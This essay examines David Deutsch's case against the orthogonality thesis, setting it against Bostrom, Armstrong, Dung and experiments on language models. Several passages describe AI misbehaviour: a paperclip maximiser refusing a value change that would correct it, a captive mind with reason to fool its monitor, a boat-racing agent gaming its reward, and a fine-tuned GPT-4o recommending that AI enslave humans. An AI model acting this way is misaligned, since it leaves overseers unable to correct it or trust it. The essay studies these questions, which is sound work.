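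Suppression could produce both stagnation and revolt if complete suppression leaves people unable to imagine anything better, while partial suppression leaves them able to resent it. That would explain why people in static societies apparently put up with their lives for thousands of generations. A human slave resents slavery because it stops them from doing everything else they want to do. Bostrom's machine would want nothing besides paperclips, so it would have no grievance. Deutsch might compare the machine to a brainwashing victim, who is wronged without feeling it, but such a victim has no motive to revolt.

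Deutsch recommends treating an AGI more like a child to be brought up than a machine to be controlled. He told Harris that "an entity that is creative has to have a morality", even if it is not conscious, because it must decide what to want and what to do. "Morality" here means any set of ideas about what to want, including a terrible one. But he expects an AGI's morality to begin as ours, since it would start out as a member of our society. Harris asked whether this assumed that we would design it to emulate us. Deutsch replied that we can't do otherwise, because "We have no culture other than ours", though he conceded that people might still be foolish enough to build a paperclip maximiser.

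This reply has gained some support since 2016, because today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But a mind can learn about a morality without sharing it, as a successful con artist does when he learns what his victims consider decent. Children are also born with affections that their parents can build on, and a program would have these only if someone knew how to put them there.

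Deutsch accepts that upbringing will sometimes fail. He has no doubt that some AGIs will turn out to be criminals or "enemies of civilization", as some humans do. But he claims that an AGI raised among mostly decent people, without having its mind shackled, would have no general tendency to become one. He wants AGIs to have full "human" rights and the same cultural membership as everyone else. He says that people in an open society choose their own rewards and don't normally keep their promises out of fear of punishment.

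The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried that robots could not make credible promises, because punishment would do little to deter a program with backup copies. Deutsch answers that a running copy needs hardware, which the original would have to share with it, so copying leaves the original with less. Courts could fine a criminal AGI, which would reduce its access to physical resources. He compares an AGI that uses a backup to escape justice to a gangster who sends his minions to commit crimes and take the blame, a tactic that existing law can already deal with.

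All this assumes that the courts are stronger than the criminal. Deutsch told Harris that knowledge "need only be misused once to end the whole project of humanity". If so, it may not be enough for AGIs to be about as law-abiding as people. He thinks we face this danger from humans anyway, and called it "racist" to think that artificial minds are more dangerous.

### Twenty thousand years in a week

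Deutsch often compares worries about AGI to worries about wayward teenagers. Harris asked him to imagine teenagers who think a million times faster than their parents. If left alone for a week, they would have the equivalent of about 20,000 years to scheme. Even if they were no cleverer than we are, their goals could move a long way from ours before anyone noticed.

Deutsch replied that before these teenagers have done 20,000 years of thinking, they will at some point be only one year ahead of us, and they would like to take us along with them. He said that if their new ideas are better than ours, we can adopt them, and if not, we can persuade them of that. Harris objected that the whole process might take minutes or hours. Deutsch answered that the technology to make it happen over years would come first, and that it would be "brain add-on technology", which we could use too.

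At a million times human speed, a year of thought takes about half a minute. Nobody could hold a useful conversation in that time, so Deutsch's reply requires the first AGIs to be much slower and to speed up gradually, with human brains speeding up at a similar rate. Harris asked what would happen if superhuman AI were easier to build than implants to speed up human brains. Deutsch found this a bit implausible, but it doesn't seem so to me. A company can speed up a program by buying more or better chips, while a brain implant needs surgery and years of trials. Nobody has yet made an implant that speeds up human thought, and language models already write much faster than people do.

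He also assumes that the teenagers will want to take us along. That requires some goodwill and enough shared values that an argument might persuade them. If the upbringing has worked, they may well have both. If it has failed, they won't listen to us just because we could understand their reasons.

Deutsch allowed, for the sake of argument, that AGIs might diverge from us. He said the gap in values would then resemble the one between us and our descendants 20,000 years from now, whose morality might look horrible to us without being so. Harris thought the AI case was worse because it would happen to us, and the machine might use our atoms for something else. Deutsch's moral realism makes the greatest difference to his attitude here, because he thinks 20,000 years of criticism would probably improve a mind's values. Bostrom sees no reason why that criticism should change the mind's final values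 at all.

### Language models and the Riemann hypothesis

Deutsch's argument is about programs that choose their own goals. Companies train today's language models to meet goals that people set, so the argument may not apply to these models, however capable they become.

Deutsch discussed the GPT-8 test for AGI with Sam Altman on 24 September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. The test, as worded in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, is whether a model that had worked out quantum gravity could also tell "its story of how it did it". Deutsch agreed to the test. The Decoder reports his view that we know people are general intelligences by "telling their story", which includes how they chose their motivations.

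His agreement is a little surprising, because in his 2019 essay Deutsch rejects the method of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. He imagines a school with daily disobedience lessons and a test at the end of term, where pupils could presumably show disobedience by not turning up. But he shares Turing's supposition that we will know an AGI when we see one, and he may have meant that we could recognise one from its story. This could be difficult, because a model trained on thousands of scientists' memoirs could write a convincing account of why it chose to work on quantum gravity even if an engineer had typed in the question.

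On 30 July 2026, Deutsch led a discussion at the University of Oxford titled *Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence*, which suggests that he remained unconvinced by language models. Less than four months later, a language model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a function that encodes the prime numbers equals zero. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) recounts that the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof "working with Claude", the company's model. He released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes running it through Lean's own checker and a second, independently written one, with no errors.

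Some of Deutsch's admirers have said that language models cannot do this kind of thing. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says in its account of Deutsch's view that the models "remix what exists in their training corpus", while people invent. Nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before, so the model cannot have copied one. The proof might still be a remix in that it combines older ideas, but much of human mathematics does that too.

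A better defence is that mathematics resembles chess. Riemann stated the problem long ago, Alpöge chose to work on it, and Lean can check whether a proof is complete, as a chess program can detect checkmate. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins argues that computers can make discoveries in closed spaces like this, including some that humans cannot. He thinks frontier science is different because scientists must first agree on what counts as data, and must invent new language for problems nobody foresaw. Quantum gravity may be such a problem.

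Deutsch could also point out that a proof is not necessarily an explanation. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls the original version of the proof unreadable to humans. On 22 November, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide that reduced the theorem to thirteen hypotheses, none of them yet proved outright. But a proof that people find hard to read may still contain new ideas, and Rubinstein wrote the guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, so AI was helping to explain the proof as well as to find it.

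I think the result counts against Deutsch's claim that creativity and obedience are incompatible, at least in mathematics. Alpöge's part in the work makes it hard to say how much of the creativity was Claude's. Still, a program working on a problem someone else had chosen helped find what mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years. If Deutsch replies that this was not real creativity, he has to accept that a program can do extremely difficult intellectual work without it, and his argument gives no reason to expect such a program to revise its goals.

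A program trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, might not keep the goals its makers intended. One reader quoted in The Deep Dish's *AI doom highlights* expects powerful enough reinforcement learning to "select for" creativity and agency. Deutsch thinks a stream of external rewards stifles creative thought. But evolution also selected our ancestors by a single standard, the number of descendants they left, and it eventually produced people who choose to be celibate. If training did something similar, the result might be an AGI in Deutsch's sense, and its makers would have no more control over its goals than evolution has over ours.

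## How much of the orthogonality thesis the argument defeats

Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible in principle, but people usually cite it to support a warning about real machines. The warning needs more than a bare possibility, so it helps to separate three claims:

- Possibility: for almost any goal, there is a possible mind that combines it with great intelligence.
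- Construction: people could build such a mind, and it would keep its goal.
- Likelihood: the powerful minds that people actually build may well have bad goals.

Deutsch's argument mainly challenges the claim that people could build a highly intelligent mind with any goal they chose, because he thinks a creative mind would not keep a goal just because its makers had chosen it. The argument also threatens the weaker claim, that such a mind could exist, but only if a mind with a single goal it cannot revise could not be highly creative.

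### From possible minds to machines people could build

Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* defends the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. It uses AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which tries out every possible program as a theory of its surroundings and pursues whatever goal it is given. Nobody could run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines asking such an agent to design a smaller one that shares its goal and could exist in our world. Anyone who rejects the thesis has to name a goal for which even AIXI would fail at this task, and so would a human society with a million years and vast resources.

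Deutsch can fairly say that AIXI is irrelevant, because it searches through all ideas instead of creating new ones. A real mind can't search through them all, so it has to be creative. The million-year society is harder for him to dismiss, since he told Harris that there are no limits on how much people can affect the universe. If a creative program with a fixed goal is physically possible, such a society could presumably find it. Deutsch therefore has to hold that the idea of such a program is incoherent, like the idea of a program that prints the largest prime number.

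Armstrong's proposed construction uses a threat, as an armed robber does. People with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. Similarly, an engineer could join a capable mind that cares above all about survival to a simple monitor that erases the mind if paperclip production falls. Together they would form a single system that pursues paperclips.

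Deutsch would call this slavery. The design also has a practical problem, because the captive mind still has its own goal and therefore a reason to fool the monitor. Greater intelligence would make it better at doing so. Armstrong expects a humanlike captive to adopt the monitor's goal before long. Some human captives do adopt their captors' goals, but others spend years planning their escape. The design could produce a lot of paperclips for a while, but nothing guarantees that it would be stable.

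Armstrong also asks why superintelligent machines should all end up with similar values when their designers would be trying to prevent it. An immoral designer, for example, would do everything possible to stop a machine from drifting towards morality. Armstrong quotes an online commentator who wondered how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Deutsch would answer that it never would, because getting better at chess doesn't make a computer a person.

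### A million paperclips or ten

Suppose engineers offer Bostrom's paperclip maximiser a change to its code that would make it care about human welfare instead. It predicts that it will make a million paperclips if it keeps its present goal and ten if it accepts the change. It scores every plan, including plans to alter itself, by the number of paperclips it expects, so it refuses. It would refuse even if it were 99 per cent sure that the new goal was morally better, because moral improvement isn't part of the score. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, compares this with offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse the pill because he can foresee the murders and doesn't want them now.

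Bostrom allows for exceptions based on the same calculation. People might trade with the maximiser only if it came to value promise-keeping for its own sake and let them verify the change. If the trade would bring in two million paperclips, the maximiser would have a good reason to change its values. He also thinks humans often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are, a problem the maximiser may not have.

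Deutsch would question the scoring rule, since he thinks goals are as open to criticism as any other idea. New knowledge might force the maximiser to think about its goal. Suppose it learns to make clips from a few hundred atoms, far too small to hold paper. Its old idea of a paperclip may not settle whether these count, so it has to work out what it is trying to maximise. This helps Deutsch's case, but reinterpreting the goal would not by itself make the machine kinder, since it could decide that the tiny clips count and fill the galaxy with them.

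On Arbital's account, the paperclip maximiser doesn't believe that paperclips are good. It only answers factual questions, such as how many paperclips each action would produce and which action would produce the most. When it takes a person apart for their atoms, it isn't disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life. If Arbital is right, the maximiser has no moral belief for Deutsch to criticise.

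He could reply that nobody can do science this way. Harris remarked, and Deutsch agreed, that people can't reach a factual claim without already valuing things like logical consistency and evidence. Scientists also have to decide which problems are interesting, usually long before anyone knows what the answers will be good for. When Michael Faraday moved magnets through coils of wire in 1831, he could not have estimated how many paperclips electric motors would one day help make. Arbital's answer is that a very intelligent maximiser would know as well as we do that open-ended research tends to produce useful results, so it would value evidence and investigate electromagnetism in order to make more paperclips.

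So the maximiser could have a reason to be curious, but it would then have to follow ideas wherever they led without ever losing its goal. Deutsch thinks a mind can do this only by making some thoughts off limits, which would damage its thinking on other subjects, because nobody knows in advance which ideas are connected. Bostrom's defenders think no thought has to be off limits, because the maximiser can consider giving up paperclips as freely as anything else and then give the idea a very low score.

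This is the central disagreement, and neither side has a proof. According to Arbital's strong form of the thesis, a paperclip maximiser needs no special defect to remain one. That would be false if only a machine that was bad at reflecting on itself could miss how pointless paperclips are. Deutsch believes something close to that. But paperclips are pointless only by some standard other than the number of paperclips, and he has not shown that a mind needs such a standard to do physics.

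### What Deutsch conceded to Harris

Deutsch told Harris that our culture has ways of correcting errors that should stop anyone from building a paperclip maximiser, but that these are imperfect and there is "no fundamental reason why that can't happen". Harris then asked whether any deep principle of computation or knowledge would prevent people from building the machine in his nightmare. "No," Deutsch said. "As I said, we have done that before." He also said he did not believe in a magical force for good.

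Harris pointed out that this was much weaker than Deutsch's claim that people can in principle understand anything another mind can. Deutsch accepted the distinction, saying that one claim was about "what must be so" and the other was about what we can achieve "if we play our cards right".

At face value, this gives up any attempt to refute the possibility claim. It is hard to reconcile with his insistence, minutes earlier, that knowledge can't exist as a hierarchy resting on an unchangeable bedrock. His remark that "we have done that before" may explain the discrepancy. Nobody had built a superintelligence, so he was probably thinking of societies that devoted themselves to terrible ends. In that case he was conceding that people could create something with a monstrous purpose, but not that it could keep that purpose fixed while continuing to make discoveries. But Harris had asked about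 a superintelligence, and Deutsch didn't reply that such a machine would be stupid.

Deutsch can still reject the construction claim, and he also disputes the likelihood claim. He told Harris that the dangers of AGI are if anything slightly smaller than those we already face from people, because AGIs will probably be "children of Western culture". He also found it almost inconceivable that a superintelligence would run short of atoms, since the universe has plenty. That is reassuring if the machine needs a large but limited supply, but a maximiser would always have a use for more atoms, and ours are among the closest.

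One of Deutsch's sympathisers has conceded more. In Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, the blogger defends the idea that an AGI could always explain its goals and that reason could persuade it. A reader, Ali Afroz, had objected that a paperclip maximiser could easily explain that it makes paperclips because its makers programmed it to. The blogger accepts that being able to explain a goal doesn't address the main worry, and admits having no proof that an AGI would be no more dangerous than a human psychopath.

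### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Even if criticism led a superintelligence to the moral truth, it might not care about acting on that truth. Motivational internalists deny that this is possible, because they think anyone who sincerely judges an act right must have some motivation to do it. Externalists think a person can make that judgement and have no motivation at all.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, examines an argument by Olle Häggström that uses internalism against Bostrom. On the argument, if there are moral truths that a superintelligence would know, and knowing them brings motivation, then a superintelligence must be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while 41 per cent favoured internalism and 45 per cent externalism. Dung thinks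 realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would reduce the number who accept the whole argument.

Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and other desires can override the motivation. A machine might not meet the condition, or might want paperclips more. But Dung argues that even the strict version would not help. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow any of it. A strict internalist would say that the professor is only using moral words and doesn't sincerely judge anything to be right. The internalist would have to say the same about a machine that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, which Dung calls "not comforting".

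This is a convincing reply to anyone who relies on internalism alone. It also fits Bostrom's point that a superb planner might never fully grasp the moral facts.

Deutsch holds that our desires are theories we can improve. If so, a person who finds fault with a desire may stop having it, and a moral belief does not have to supply a separate motive. Dung suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. But Deutsch had already mentioned people who decide never to eat, and hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a political cause.

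Some desires survive criticism that the person accepts. Bernard Madoff ran an enormous investment fraud for many years, and when he pleaded guilty in 2009 he told the court he had known it was wrong. He still went on taking people's savings until he could no longer pay the investors who wanted their money back. Deutsch could correctly say that Madoff had failed to resolve a conflict between his ideas, but an AGI might fail in the same way.

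Deutsch discussed these questions again in *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, a podcast interview that Reuben Adams released on 12 February 2026. Adams was puzzled by Deutsch's views on AI risk and wanted to know why he thinks AGIs will be no more dangerous than humans. The interview includes a segment of about ten minutes on the orthogonality thesis and Hitler, followed by one on whether AGIs might be bad at morality. An earlier segment is about whether moral arguments always change what we do.

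A mind that is open to persuasion in principle may be impossible to persuade in practice, especially when it controls who is allowed to speak. Hitler's aims, for example, depended on false theories about race and history, so someone who shares Deutsch's general outlook can describe them as errors that criticism could expose. Many people did expose them, but it still took armies to stop him.

### Other doubts about the thesis

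Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, whose work Dung discusses, argue that if humans can reconsider whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence should be able to as well. Dung agrees that it could but says it might have no motive to change its goals, since a new goal would usually mean fewer paperclips. Deutsch could reply that people usually begin to doubt their goals because they notice a conflict between two things they believe, whether or not they want to doubt them or think doubt would be useful. This explains how a mind could change its goals without a motive for doing so, at least if it has more than one value.

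Peter Railton bases his doubts on human psychology. He points to evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones, and suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to understand the world depend on each other. If artificial minds develop similarly, removing their moral sensitivity might damage the rest of their intelligence. As Dung notes, Railton does not say that every possible superintelligence would be moral. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a similar position in his 2023 blog post *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?* He accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, but thinks that separating intelligence from decent goals to that extent normally takes some effort. Both men dispute how likely it is that a highly intelligent mind would lack decent goals, and their case is easier to test than Deutsch's because it doesn't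 depend on what every creative mind must be like.

The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen agree with Deutsch that an AGI would be free to reject the values its makers gave it. They told Reid Blackman, in *Existentialist Risk*, that this freedom makes it impossible to align an AGI with human morality. An AGI could reject good values as easily as bad ones, so Deutsch needs his moral realism to explain why the changes should tend to be improvements. The psychologist Lance Bush, replying to Deep Dish, doubts that they would. He says that people also propose, criticise and discard ideas about music and food, and that nobody expects them all to end up with the same tastes.

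Dwarkesh Patel attacks an earlier step, Deutsch's view that the ability to create explanations is all or nothing. The summary of Patel's January 2022 essay, *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, is that this view "cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". According to the notes to *Universality and IQ*, a podcast episode about the essay, the essay is really a defence of IQ theory. But one example Patel gave Deutsch in an interview also matters for orthogonality. A cat that wants to open a door may climb onto a counter and jump onto the handle without having seen another cat do it. Patel thinks this looks like a conjecture followed by a test.

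Deutsch answered that the cat is running a very sophisticated inherited program, which can deal with situations no cat has met before. He distinguished this from creativity, such as telling a story around a campfire. His argument faces some trouble whether or not the cat is creative. If the cat is making conjectures, it makes them to serve drives it can't question. If it isn't, then a fixed program can solve unfamiliar problems without creativity, and a far more capable one might be dangerous without it too.

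### Values that change in training

Dung finds some support for Bostrom in reinforcement learning, where engineers can choose almost any reward and the system becomes skilled at getting it. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The program became very good at steering in circles to hit the same few targets over and over, although OpenAI wanted it to finish the race. Dung leaves open whether engineers could train a general ability to solve complex problems with just as wide a choice of rewards.

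Later experiments tested more general systems. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with insecure code, without warning the user. They then asked it about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were malicious or otherwise badly misaligned, and some recommended that AI enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

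Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that they could reverse this kind of change by training a model on a few hundred harmless examples. So a small amount of training can make a capable model's apparent values much worse and then better again, without anyone giving it a reason to change its mind. That counts against the hope that capable models will keep good values by themselves. But Betley's result is also somewhat encouraging for Railton and Aaronson. Training the model in one bad habit made its answers on quite different subjects worse, which suggests that skills and values are not fully independent in these models.

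Deutsch could deny that either experiment concerns AGI. On his account, a system that takes on new values from a few thousand examples, without weighing any argument for them, is not creating moral knowledge. He could even cite the results as evidence of how little these models resemble people. But the likelihood claim covers every powerful machine people may build, including those that don't count as people, and his argument gives no reason to think those machines would be safe.
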